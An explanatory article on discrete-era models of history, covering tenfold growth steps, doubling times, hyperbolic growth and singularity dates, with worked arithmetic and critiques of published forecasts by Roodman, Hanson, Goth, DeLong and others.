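# Discrete-era models of history: accelerating growth through tenfold steps in capability

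## What a discrete-era model is and the terms it uses

Discrete-era models of history divide long-run human progress into eras, each ending when some measure of human capability has grown by a fixed factor. The basic version uses a factor of ten, and the measure is usually the size of the world economy or population. Because growth has sped up over the long run, later eras tend to be shorter, with early ones lasting thousands of years and recent ones about a century. Economists, demographers and writers on the future of technology have built models of this general kind, some to describe the past compactly and some to estimate when the rate of economic growth might next change.

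### Growth rates, doubling times and tenfold times

A growth rate is the yearly increase in a quantity as a share of its size. An economy growing at 3% a year adds three dollars of output for every hundred it already produces, and the added output then grows too. Growth is continuous if each addition starts growing immediately instead of at the end of the year. Most of the mathematics in this subject is based on continuous growth.

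The doubling time and the tenfold time both express a growth rate in years. At a continuous growth rate of 3% a year, a quantity doubles in about 23 years (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.03) and grows tenfold in about 77 (2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 0.03). The starting size makes no difference, so growing from $1 billion to $10 billion at 3% takes as long as growing from $10 trillion to $100 trillion. At any constant rate, a tenfold rise takes as long as about 3.32 doublings, since 2 to the power 3.32 is about 10.

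Three percent is a realistic example. According to the data website HumanProgress, the world economy has grown by an average of slightly more than 3% a year since 1900, compared with 1.3% for most of the nineteenth century and 0.3% for the three centuries before that. Treated as continuous rates, these averages give the following times.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
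|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 231 years | 768 years |
| 1820–1900 | 1.3% | 53 years | 177 years |
| Since 1900 | 3% | 23 years | 77 years |

An economy's tenfold time is how long it would take to grow tenfold at a given growth rate, so an economy can have a tenfold time without completing a tenfold rise. For example, world output only about tripled between 1500 and 1820, but its growth rate over that period still implies a tenfold time.

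These figures are based on gross world product (GWP), humanity's total economic output in a year. GWP is the worldwide counterpart of gross domestic product, which Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* defines as the value added each year by the production of goods and services in a country or region. Statisticians adjust the figures for inflation and for differences in living costs. Our World in Data's series begins in 1 CE. For earlier dates, researchers mostly multiply a guess at the population by an income near subsistence. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which starts at the end of the last ice age, in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people at $400 each, or a world product of $1.6 billion.

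Authors also use dollars of different years. HumanProgress puts the world economy at $121 trillion in 2018, while Roodman, using 1990 dollars, puts it at $74 trillion in 2019. Changing the base year for prices rescales the whole series but leaves the growth rates roughly the same.

### The logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal ratios. The gridlines read $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and so on, each ten times the one below. On an ordinary chart, the same distance always represents the same amount, so each gridline might add another $10 trillion.

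This makes growth at a constant rate, which economists call exponential growth, easy to recognise. The quantity takes the same time to cross each space, so its line is straight, and a steeper line means a higher rate. If the rate is rising, the quantity crosses each space faster than the one below, and the line bends upward.

Exponential growth at a constant rate bends upward on an ordinary chart, so an upward bend there doesn't show that the growth rate has risen. The newsletter Roots of Progress illustrates the difference between the two kinds of chart with two examples. The output of the United Kingdom over 200 years looks like a rising curve on an ordinary chart and a nearly straight line on a logarithmic one. World output over the last 2,000 years still bends upward on a logarithmic chart, so its growth rate must have risen.

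Some published charts also use a logarithmic scale for time, counting years backwards from a future date. Roodman counts back from 2047. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, uses 2050 and calls that choice somewhat arbitrary. A straight line on such a chart means growth that continually speeds up and would reach infinity at the date from which the chart counts, rather than exponential growth.

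### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

Growth is exponential when its mechanism works the same way at every size. Roots of Progress gives the example of a savings account, in which each dollar earns the same return no matter how many dollars the account holds. Two such accounts combined grow at the same rate as either one alone.

The world economy has not grown at a constant rate. In the data table of *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's essay, world product rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $2.87 billion in 4000 BCE, so it had not doubled after 6,000 years. It doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses a similar series by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, finds that growth rates range over five orders of magnitude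 and concludes that a constant rate describes them poorly.

Early figures of this sort are uncertain, but growth must once have been much slower than it is now, whatever their exact values. Roots of Progress quotes a calculation by Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown at 2% a year for the previous thousand years, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, far too little to keep anyone alive. Similarly, if total output had grown at a continuous 3% a year to reach Roodman's figure of $74 trillion in 2019, the entire world economy in about 1155 would have been $400, enough for one person's subsistence, when several hundred million people were alive.

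Growth that is faster than exponential may or may not reach infinity in finite time, and a small change in the equation can determine which. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an example of each kind in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, his survey of mathematical models. A quantity whose growth rate rises in step with the logarithm of its size accelerates forever but remains finite at every date. If the growth rate rises with the square of the logarithm instead, the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date.

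Growth is called hyperbolic when its rate rises with size strongly enough to produce such a date, although some authors reserve the word for one particular formula. The date is called a finite-time singularity. No real economy can become infinite, and Sandberg treats these dates much as physicists treat the infinities in theories of gravity, as a sign that the model no longer applies. The model may still fit the years before the singularity.

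### The basic model

A discrete-era model divides history into eras according to the growth of a capability measure. This measure is usually gross world product (GWP), but population or an index of technology would also work. The modeler marks the date of each tenfold step, when the measure reaches ten times its value at the previous mark. The time between consecutive marks is an era.

Eras all have the same length if the measure grew exponentially throughout, and they get shorter if growth accelerated. The next step is to check whether they shrink by a regular factor. Suppose, for illustration, that three eras in a row lasted 4,000, 1,000 and 250 years. The step rate, meaning the number of tenfold steps completed per year, is then four times as high in each era as in the one before. That multiple is the speed-up factor. If the eras had instead lasted 4,000, 1,000 and 900 years, growth would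 still have accelerated, but not by a regular factor, and there would be little basis for forecasting the fourth era. If the step rate holds steady within an era, the era's length can be calculated from it with simple arithmetic.

This procedure places the marks using only the numbers, without reference to farming, printing or steam power, so an era can begin in an uneventful century.

Ten is a convention. It suits decimal numbers and the gridlines of a logarithmic chart, but any fixed factor above one would do, and most authors publish in other units. The nearest published relative of the basic model is a blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, which lists successive doublings of world output since the year 0. They took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the doubling that began in 1995 had lasted more than 20 years when the post appeared. (The post uses a version of DeLong's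 series that leaves out the benefit of new kinds of goods, which is why its last doubling is slower than Roodman's.)

The choice of unit affects which changes in growth are visible. In the list of doublings, growth stops accelerating after 1975. Tenfold steps hide this slowdown, because the three doublings since 1960 on that list make only an eightfold rise, which fits inside a single step. Longer eras average out wars, plagues and errors in the estimates, but they leave fewer eras to compare.

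### Three families of published model

Published models fall into three families, and only some of them began as models of eras at all.

Models of growth modes divide history into a few long periods of roughly constant exponential growth, each much faster than the last. The best known, from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), has modes of hunting, farming and industry. Models built on dated lists of major turning points measure how the gaps between them shrink. This approach goes back at least to 1947, when the French writer François Meyer used four dates. Smooth-curve models fit a single accelerating curve to population or output, as the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did for world population in 1960. Such a curve can be divided into tenfold steps afterwards.

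The word "era" therefore has different meanings in different models. In the basic model, an era is a period of growth by a fixed factor. A growth mode lasts as long as its growth rate does and may contain several tenfold steps. Hanson puts farming at about 7.6 doublings of world product, or a little over two tenfold steps. On an event list, an era runs from one chosen event to the next, whether or not anyone has measured the growth in between.

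### Breaks and forecasts

One of the two recurring disputes in this subject is whether the eras are real breaks in history or arbitrary divisions of a smooth curve. Any quantity that grows enough can be divided into tenfold steps, so finding eras in the record is not evidence that anything changed at their boundaries. That evidence has to come from the growth rate. If history consists of distinct modes, the growth rate plotted against the size of the economy should stay flat for long stretches and rise suddenly between them, whereas smooth acceleration should produce a steady rise.

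Steps and a smooth curve are hard to tell apart by eye because the data are noisy and there are few early estimates. Hanson sees steps in history, while *Hyperbolic growth* describes it as a gradual change, with periods of faster and slower acceleration. On Roodman's chart with two logarithmic scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line, although the accompanying statistical tests support a single smooth curve less strongly than the chart suggests. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that some stretches of history accelerated smoothly while others began with a real break.

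The other dispute is over whether the pattern can be used to forecast. If each era has been shorter than the last by some regular factor, extending the pattern gives a length for the next one. Von Foerster and colleagues extended their population curve and arrived at an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after they published, and the rate had halved by 2020.

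Economic output has stayed closer to its long-run trend than population has, but AI Impacts finds that it too fell well behind during the twentieth century. AI Impacts leaves open whether a forecaster should trust the long acceleration or the recent slowdown. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether growth before the modern period was hyperbolic at all, arguing that the better-grounded datasets are at least weakly in tension with that idea.

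Deciding whether past growth had breaks would not settle the dispute over forecasts. Cold Takes points out that a history of separate growth modes could also lead to a dramatic acceleration this century, if another mode arrives on something like the earlier schedule. The schedule is the weak point because a smooth curve comes with a rule for continuing it, whereas a series of modes gives no strong reason to expect the next one to resemble the last in timing or speed.

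## How the step rate gives the length of each era

Extending a series of eras requires the step rate in the current era and the speed-up factor that converts it into the next era's rate. The resulting era lengths depend heavily on whether growth jumps at the start of each era or rises throughout it.

### From a growth rate to a series of eras

Call the starting value of the capability measure level 0. Level n is then 10^n times the start, so an economy that begins at $50 trillion reaches level 1 at $500 trillion and level 2 at $5,000 trillion. At a constant continuous growth rate g, the measure multiplies by e^(gT) over T years, and setting that equal to ten gives the era length:

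T = ln(10) / g ≈ 2.303 / g

At 3% a year this gives the 77 years found earlier, or a step rate of 0.013.

Now suppose that the speed-up factor is the same from each era to the next, and call it k. The first era lasts T years, the second T/k, the third T/k², and so on. This is a geometric series, a list in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. When k is above one, its infinitely many terms add up to a finite number of years. To find the total, call it S. Everything after the first era is a copy of the whole series shrunk by a factor of k, so S = T + S/k, which rearranges to:

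S = T / (1 − 1/k)

In the earlier illustration, with eras of 4,000, 1,000 and 250 years, k is 4 and the whole series takes 5,333 years. The first three eras take 5,250 of those years, and the infinitely many later eras take the remaining 83, including about 63 for the fourth.

If the speed-up factor is k, each era therefore takes up a share 1 − 1/k of the time left when it opens. That share is half if k is 2, three quarters if k is 4 and nine tenths if k is 10. When k is high, most of that time falls in the current era, so an error in the era's length accounts for nearly all the error in the final date.

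If k equals one, every era lasts T years, the series has no end, and growth is exponential. If k is below one, each era is longer than the last and growth keeps slowing, but the measure still passes every level eventually. With k at one half, for example, the eras last T, 2T, 4T and so on, and the measure grows roughly as the 3.3rd power of elapsed time.

The cases swap when we run the model backwards. With k above one, each earlier era is longer than the next, and the past has no beginning. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) recall in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that von Foerster and colleagues traced their population curve back to a single person, whom they called Adam, and got a date nearly 200 billion years ago. With k below one, the past is finite, and the measure starts from zero at a definite date.

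An economics paper that Sandberg discusses rejects both cases. It accepts a law for the growth of knowledge only if knowledge neither becomes infinite nor starts from nothing at a finite date, and only k = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg's view that a model can be useful without holding at its singularity answers this objection at both ends of the series. For example, the curve can be used for the last thousand years even if the 200-billion-year-old Adam it implies is not real.

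### Eras that shorten irregularly

Eras that keep getting shorter do not always add up to a finite total. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard counterexample, in which the nth step takes 1/n units of time. If each step is tenfold and the first era lasts 100 years, the next three last 50, 33 and 25 years. The first thousand eras take about 750 years, and the total grows without limit. If the nth era instead lasts 100/n² years, the first four last 100, 25, 11 and 6 years, and the total never exceeds about 164 years. The first case corresponds to the one of Sandberg's two logarithmic growth laws that stays finite at every date, and the second case to the one that does not.

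Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, an essay on Hanson's growth modes, suggests that the jumps in growth rate get smaller with each new mode, from about 250-fold for agriculture to 60-fold for industry and 15-fold for the next mode. Its author dislikes roughly constant jumps because they lead to a mathematical singularity. The 15-fold jump would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to one.

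Dividing the speed-up factor by four each time soon gives factors below one, meaning that growth slows down, so the essay prefers a series that levels off at one. This avoids a singularity only if the factors fall towards one quickly enough. In the series 100, 25, 11, 6, for example, the factors are 4, 2.25 and 1.78, and they keep falling towards one, but the total is still finite. Two past factors cannot establish how quickly later ones will fall.

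### The smooth equation

A constant speed-up factor has an exact counterpart in a smooth curve. The equation is:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

Here y is the capability measure, a is a constant and B is the acceleration exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a·y^B. When y rises tenfold, the growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 10^B, and so:

k = 10^B

If B is zero, k is one and growth is exponential. If B is one, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy and k is ten. If B is negative, k is less than one.

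The same calculation works for steps of any size. If steps are doublings, the rate rises by a factor of 2^B per doubling, which is 1.46 when B is 0.55. A tenfold step is 3.32 doublings, so it multiplies the rate by 3.5, the same as 10^0.55. For any published series, B is the logarithm of the speed-up factor divided by the logarithm of the step size.

The doubling times listed in *Hyperbolic growth*, for example, shrink from 1,000 years to 20 over eight intervals, by an average factor of 1.63 per interval. This makes B about 0.7 and the speed-up per tenfold step about 5. Changing the unit does not affect the exponent B, but one extra data point can. If the list had stopped one doubling earlier, at 15 years, B would have been about 0.87.

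The smooth equation also gives the date of the singularity directly. Ord sets out the general method. The time needed for a small gain in y is the gain divided by the speed of growth at that point, and adding up these slices from the present value to infinity gives the total. For this equation the sum, an integral, comes to a simple result, which also follows from Roodman's solution:

years to singularity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

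Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, works through the case where B equals one. He measures artificial intelligence by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, a continuous growth rate of 46% a year. In his model, performance grows a hundredfold at that constant rate until machines match their human designers. The machines then take over the design work, and the growth rate becomes proportional to their performance. The hundredfold growth makes up the first two tenfold eras, which last five years each. All the later eras together last 1/0.46, or about 2.2 years, and the first of them takes nearly two.

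Kendiukhov offers these numbers as an illustration, and the figure for the human level of intelligence is close to a guess. But because growth up to the handover is exponential, changing that figure by a factor of ten moves the date of the singularity by only about five years.

### A worked example

For an economy growing at 3% a year with B at 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world product, the speed-up factor is 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

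In the simplest version, growth stays at 3% until output has risen tenfold, then jumps to 10.6% until it has risen tenfold again, and so on. The first era lasts 77 years, and all eras together last 77/(1 − 1/3.5), or about 107 years.

In the smooth version, the growth rate rises continuously with output. The singularity formula gives a total of 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or 61 years. The first era lasts the usual share of that, 1 − 1/k or 72%, which is 44 years.

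| Era | Growth rate at the start | Years, with growth constant within the era | Years, with growth rising continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 76.8 | 43.5 |
| 2 | 10.6% | 21.6 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 38% | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 134% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| All later eras | higher still | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 106.9 | 60.6 |

The two versions use the same B and the same starting growth, but they differ by 46 years because the constant version calculates each era's length from its opening rate. On the smooth curve, growth rises from 3% to 10.6% during the first era, while the constant version applies 3%, the era's slowest rate, throughout. It does the same in every later era, so it overstates the length of each by the same factor, ln(k)/(1 − 1/k), which is 1.76 here.

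Using the closing rate instead gives results that are too short: 22 years for the first era and 30 for the total. A decent shortcut is to use the growth rate at the middle of the era on a logarithmic chart, where output is about 3.2 times its starting value. That rate is 5.65%, which gives 41 years for the first era, 6% too short.

The size of the error depends on the step. If the modeler updates the growth rate at every doubling instead of every tenfold rise, the total falls from 107 years to 73. Updating only at every hundredfold rise increases it to 167. The choice of ten over two does not affect B, but it does change any forecast that assumes constant growth within each era. The error does not affect the ratios between eras, since both columns of the table shrink by a factor of 3.5 from row to row. Measured era lengths can therefore give a sound estimate of B, even though an era's opening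 growth rate gives a poor estimate of its length.

The formula that assumes a constant rate within each era is right for Hanson's growth modes, where the growth rate is roughly constant, but it is a bad approximation when the era boundaries are only marks on a smooth curve of accelerating growth.

Ord also retells a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which digital researchers keep doubling computing speeds, and each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and the whole series takes four years. This total is correct if the researchers speed up only when the new machines arrive. If they speed up continuously as the hardware improves, the same starting rate gives a total of 2.9 years.

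The singularity formula also provides a quick check on published dates. Roodman's median date of 2047 is 28 years after his last data point, less than half the 61 years in the example, although B is the same. Ignoring the random shocks in his model, a wait of 28 years requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth was a little over half that, because the economy had fallen behind his fitted curve. Two forecasters who agree on the exponent will therefore differ by decades if one starts from the curve and the other from the latest growth figure.

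Bellina and colleagues fit a similar curve to world output, with B at one half, and place the singularity about 28 years after 2018. To test the fit, they use their growth equation to predict output growth for the following year and get 3.6%, close to the real figure. But with B at one half, growth of 3.6% puts the singularity 55 years away. The dates differ because they lose a factor of two between their growth equation and its solution. Either their date is much too early, or the fitted curve has output growing at about 7% in 2018 and doesn't match the record.

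### Cutting by level and cutting by time

The eras so far are defined by level. Each step has a fixed size but its duration varies, so infinitely many steps can fit into a finite number of years. A modeler can instead divide history by time, fixing the duration of each period and letting its growth vary. Then there is no singularity, however strongly growth accelerates, because, as Ord explains, only finitely many periods come before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

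Suppose the economy in the example adjusts its growth rate only once every ten years, according to its size at the time. Output then no longer becomes infinite, but its later values are hardly more believable. In year 60, when the smooth curve is within a year of reaching infinity, output is 32 times its starting value. It is 239 times that value in year 70 and about 107,000 times in year 80, and by year 90 the multiple has 82 digits.

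Roodman makes the same point with a toy economy in which output depends on technology, labor and capital, and all three grow by reinvestment. Output rises from 1 to 4 in the first generation and to 36 in the second. Applying his rule twice more gives 1,764 and then about 3.3 million. The fourth generation contains more than three tenfold steps, and each later generation would contain more, but never infinitely many. He thinks the lack of a true infinity does little to rule out an economy that becomes stupendously large.

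Bellina and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. Their models describe growth as the recombination of existing elements, such as tools or ideas, in time steps of fixed length. With fixed steps, the models never reach infinity in a finite time. The singularity appears only when the authors shrink the time step towards zero to get a smooth equation. They argue that because real systems are discrete and finite, a singularity date has practically no connection with any real limit or slowdown.

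The general point is sound, but one of their illustrations does not support it. They fit a smooth curve to 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, and the curve reaches its singularity around 2057. Then they step forward from one milestone to the next. Starting in 1970, the gaps are 45, 30 and 20 years, which puts milestones in about 2015, 2045 and 2065. Because the last date falls after 2057, they conclude that the idea of a singularity does not apply to the discrete model.

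Stepping from event to event, however, divides history by level, with one milestone as the unit. The gaps in their calculation shrink by a constant factor of 1.513, so they form a geometric series that sums to 45/(1 − 1/1.513), or about 133 years. Infinitely many milestones would therefore arrive before roughly 2103. The procedure postpones the singularity by 46 years, largely because it holds the rate constant between events, whereas fixed time steps would have removed it.

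The right way to divide history into eras depends on whether any part of the real process takes a minimum amount of time. If a child takes two decades to grow up or a factory takes two years to build, eras cannot keep shrinking in proportion forever. Sandberg mentions a population model by the physicist Sergei Kapitza that includes such a limit. Growth in the model is proportional to the square of the population, but Kapitza allows for the finite pace of human reproduction, which turns the singularity into a point of inflection around the year 2000. In Ord's case of AI systems that help to build their successors, the corresponding limit is the time that one round of that process takes.

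### Published models with a fixed ratio

No published model appears to define its eras by explicit tenfold levels of capability. The closest models specify the ratio between the lengths of successive periods but not how much anything grows in each, so they have a speed-up factor but no B unless someone supplies the growth figures.

Sandberg's survey includes a model by Gerald Hawkins, who dated what he called mindsteps, or fundamental shifts in human thinking. In his equation, which is based on five data points, each gap between mindsteps is a quarter of the one before. It puts mindsteps at about 6100 BCE, 11 CE, 1543, 1926 and 2021, with the next in 2045. The first gap in the series is 24,512 years, so the gaps add up to 24,512/(1 − 1/4), or about 32,700 years, and the dates converge on 2053.

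The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) uses a ratio of two in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*. He counts back from about 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. He places writing and the first high civilizations 64 lifetimes before that date, and each later turning point half as far from it as the one before. He allows an error of about 10% on each date. In LePoire (2019), each phase of history is about a third as long as the last, so two phases shorten the time scale ninefold.

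### Goth's estimate

Aidan Goth's *The next technological revolution could come this century*, a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the plainest use of a fixed ratio as a forecast. Some people consider the idea that this century could be the most important in history so unlikely that it would need overwhelming evidence, and Goth asks only whether the historical record justifies that much initial doubt.

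The note counts two technological revolutions since *Homo sapiens* appeared 300,000 years ago. The Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, began after about 2,900 centuries, and the Industrial Revolution followed 88 centuries later. The second wait was 33 times shorter than the first. If the next is 33 times shorter again, it will last 88²/2,900, or 2.7 centuries. Goth dates the Industrial Revolution to about 200 years ago, so the next revolution would be due in about 70 years.

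The lengths of the revolutions have a similar ratio. The Neolithic Revolution took about 2,000 years in any one place, and the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years in Britain, a ratio of 25. If the ratio stayed the same, the next revolution would take about three years (80²/2,000). Goth admits that the 2,000-year figure is very rough. If it were 200 years instead, the next revolution would take about 30 years.

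The arithmetic is correct, but it squares the second wait, so a small percentage error in that number roughly doubles in the result. The figure of 88 centuries is also an odd choice, because it counts from the end of the Neolithic transition in the places where farming began, whereas the first wait runs up to the start of that transition. The dates below assume an Industrial Revolution in about 1820, except in the last row.

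| Change to Goth's figures | First wait (centuries) | Second wait (centuries) | Next wait (years) | Next revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,900 | 88 | 267 | about 2090 |
| Count from the start of farming, 10,000 years ago | 2,900 | 98 | 331 | about 2150 |
| Count from the start of farming, 12,000 years ago | 2,880 | 118 | 483 | about 2300 |
| Count from the worldwide end of the Neolithic transition | 2,900 | 58 | 116 | about 1935 |
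| *Homo sapiens* appears 200,000 years ago | 1,900 | 88 | 408 | about 2230 |
| Industrial Revolution begins in 1760 | 2,900 | 87.4 | 263 | about 2023 |

All but one of these changes affect a single date, and the exception, starting farming 12,000 years ago, barely alters the first wait. Yet the resulting dates for the next revolution span more than 350 years, from before the Second World War to the twenty-fourth century. The rule also gives strange results when applied for more than one step. The revolution after next would follow only eight years later, and all the others within months of that one.

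Goth supports the constant ratio with an argument about population. The argument assumes that revolutions arrive at random, but that each takes the same number of human-years on average, where a human-year is one person living for one year. A larger population accumulates human-years faster, so the waits between revolutions shrink. Goth reports simulations in which the waits shrink by the same factor each time if population growth is proportional to population (B = 1).

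Algebra confirms this. When B is one, population equals a constant C divided by the time left until the singularity. Adding up the human-years shows that every N human-years divide the time left by the constant factor e^(N/C). This holds only when B is one. With a lower exponent, such as 0.55, the waits still shrink, but the ratio between successive waits drifts towards one. With a higher exponent, only a finite number of revolutions happen before the singularity.

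The argument is weakest for the one wait that Goth wants to forecast. Population growth stopped rising with population in the 1960s, as the note partly acknowledges. If population levels off, equal numbers of human-years take equal numbers of calendar years, and the speed-up factor returns to one. The waits are also random. In the kind of process Goth assumes, one wait in ten is shorter than about a tenth of the average and one in ten is longer than 2.3 times the average, so two observed waits are very weak evidence of the underlying ratio.

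Goth concedes most of this, writing that two revolutions are too few even to judge the assumption by eye and that other evidence should far outweigh the result. The estimate is close to worthless as a forecast, but it serves its stated purpose better. A revolution this century looks unremarkable across a wide range of reasonable dates, so someone who wants to start from extreme doubt needs grounds other than the spacing of past revolutions.

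## Choosing a measure of capability and cutting the record into tenfold steps

Goth chose two revolutions by judgment, whereas the basic model takes its dates from a measured series. By Roodman's figures, world population rose about 1,900-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and average output per person rose 24-fold. GWP, their product, rose 46,000-fold. These increases amount to 3.3 tenfold steps in population, 1.4 in output per person and 4.7 in GWP.

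### What each measure assumes

Measuring capability by population assumes that better technology leads to more people, while measuring it by output per person assumes that better technology raises living standards. Gross world product (GWP) counts both, so a world with twice as many people and the same output per person counts as twice as capable. Roodman prefers GWP to population because he thinks economic output better indicates a society's capacity to innovate.

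Output per person is a poor measure of capability over the long run because it barely changed for most of history. In Roodman's series it completes its only tenfold step in about 1972, and three quarters of that step, on a logarithmic scale, came after 1820. When Roodman fitted his growth equation to the series, the acceleration exponent B was 1.7, a fiftyfold speed-up per tenfold step, compared with about 0.55 for both population and GWP. The equation also fit the data poorly. In more than half of the histories he simulated from it, income went to infinity before 6600 BCE.

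Population, by contrast, worked well as a measure of capability until recently. When most people live near subsistence, a better crop or tool produces extra food, more children survive, and the population grows, leaving less land per person, until income per person falls back. DeLong, in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, adds a social reason. In poor patriarchal societies, people without surviving sons had little standing in old age, and when population grows slowly, about a third of people end up without a surviving son. Families therefore used any spare resources to raise more children.

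DeLong (2026) illustrates this with a toy economy in which technology improves by 0.05% a year and ideas matter twice as much as scarce resources for productivity. Income then holds steady when population grows twice as fast as technology, at 0.1% a year. DeLong also assumes that population grows by 1% a year when living standards are 40% above subsistence. If population growth is proportional to the margin above subsistence, growth of 0.1% needs living standards only about 4% above subsistence. Population in this economy would rise tenfold every 2,300 years with no improvement in the average person's living standards.

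Population was once a good proxy for output. In Roodman's series, population growth accounts for 91% of the growth in GWP from 10,000 BCE to 1500 (measured in logarithms, so that the shares add up), but only 43% since 1820 and 33% since 2000. DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, found that world population grew faster as income rose from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War. After that, richer populations increasingly had fewer children, so population was no longer a good measure of technological capability.

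### DeLong's index of useful ideas

In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong also tries to measure technology directly, using an index of humanity's stock of useful ideas equal to average income multiplied by the square root of population. DeLong (2026) gives the same rule in terms of growth in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, where the index grows at the rate of income per person plus half the rate of population. Population gets some weight because supporting more people from the same land takes better technique, but it gets less than full weight because each extra person can also work and think.

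If income per person stays flat, the index rises tenfold only when population rises a hundredfold. Changing the exponent on population from one half to zero would turn the index into income per person, and changing it to one would turn it into GWP. On Roodman's figures since 10,000 BCE, exponents of zero, one half and one give 1.4, 3.0 and 4.7 tenfold steps, respectively. DeLong says he is not firmly committed to the square root, but the number of eras depends heavily on it.

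DeLong sets the index at 1 in 1870. It stands at 0.062 in 8000 BCE, 0.29 in 150 CE, 0.46 in 1500 and 27.1 in 2024. If growth was steady between the dates he gives, the index reached ten times its 8000 BCE level in about 1690, completing the first tenfold step, and a hundred times that level in about 1955, completing the second. The first era lasts about 9,700 years and includes farming, writing, the Roman Empire and printing. The second lasts about 270 years.

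These levels include a guess about foragers' incomes. DeLong puts the population in 8000 BCE at 5 million. With that figure and a population of about 1.3 billion in 1870, the index implies that the average forager was about as well off as the average person in 1870, and that income had fallen by more than a fifth by 3000 BCE. The economic historian Gregory Clark similarly argues in his chapter *The Logic of the Malthusian* that people in the farming societies of 1800 lived no better than their remote ancestors and probably worse. Roodman instead assumes a starting income of $400 a head. Applying DeLong's formula to Roodman's figures moves the first tenfold step from 1690 to about 1060.

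DeLong calls all these numbers guesses, and they change between his posts. In his 2026 class notes, technology grows 80% over the century from 1775, while in the earlier post it grows 0.33% a year from 1770 to 1870, or 39% over the century.

He also uses the index to divide history into ages, so his scheme resembles the basic model but with a smaller step. A new age should start each time the index roughly doubles or, before 1500, rises by a factor of about 1.4. He follows this rule loosely. His medieval age starts in 800, though the index had risen only 7% since 150. From 1870 his ages last 35 years each, apart from one of 25, because he assumes fairly steady growth of at least 2.1% a year. On this index, growth jumped around 1870 and has not clearly accelerated since.

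### Flat incomes and rising capability

DeLong uses the index to answer the economist Steven Landsburg, who wrote in 2007 that for the first 99,800 years of modern humanity "nothing happened" to most people's quality of life. The index rises more than sevenfold between 8000 BCE and 1500, even though DeLong estimates that income per person was lower in 1500 than in 8000 BCE.

The archaeologist Ian Morris makes the same objection with different evidence in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022). He estimates that average incomes rose by less than 50% between 1000 BCE and 175 CE and had lost some of that gain by 1350, but the population of the largest states grew thirtyfold over the whole period. Diets and health in 1500 were typically no better than in 4000 BCE, but Morris estimates from excavated houses that people's material goods roughly tripled.

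This is a good reason not to use income per person as the measure. It is weaker evidence for any particular rate of progress, because DeLong's formula assumes that population growth reflects better technology. If people settled an empty continent with the tools they already had, their numbers would rise and the index would count the increase as new ideas.

The index also covers only necessities and simple conveniences. DeLong has found no defensible way to value luxuries, culture or the techniques by which some people dominate others. In the 2026 notes he tries multiplying income by the variety of goods and by lifespan, which makes people today 640 times as rich as their preindustrial ancestors (16 × 10 × 4) instead of 16 times, or 2.8 tenfold steps instead of 1.2. He doubts that such a number means much.

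Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. *The Measure of Civilization* describes his index, which combines energy use per person, organization, information technology and the capacity to make war, rather than starting from income. City size stands in for organization. Morris scores only the most developed part, or core, of the East and of the West at each date. The Western core lay around the eastern Mediterranean for most of the time since the Ice Age and had moved to North America by 2000.

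Such an index follows the leading societies, whereas GWP also rises when poorer countries catch up. The index is awkward to cut into tenfold steps because its four parts grew by very different amounts, so the date at which the total has risen tenfold depends on each part's weight.

### How researchers build the long series

Roodman and many others rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for the population figures behind their output series.

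| Period | Basis of the population figures | Basis of income per person in Roodman's series |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10,000 BCE | Guessed density multiplied by inhabited area | Assumed subsistence, $400 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Mostly archaeology and the density that each kind of farming could support | Filled in between $400 and $467 |
| 1 to 1500 | The same, plus Roman and Chinese censuses | Angus Maddison's estimates for 1, 1000 and 1500, filled in between |
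| 1500 to 1820 | Maddison's estimates, from increasingly full records | Maddison's estimates for a few dates |
| Since 1820 | Increasingly, modern censuses | Increasingly, national accounts |

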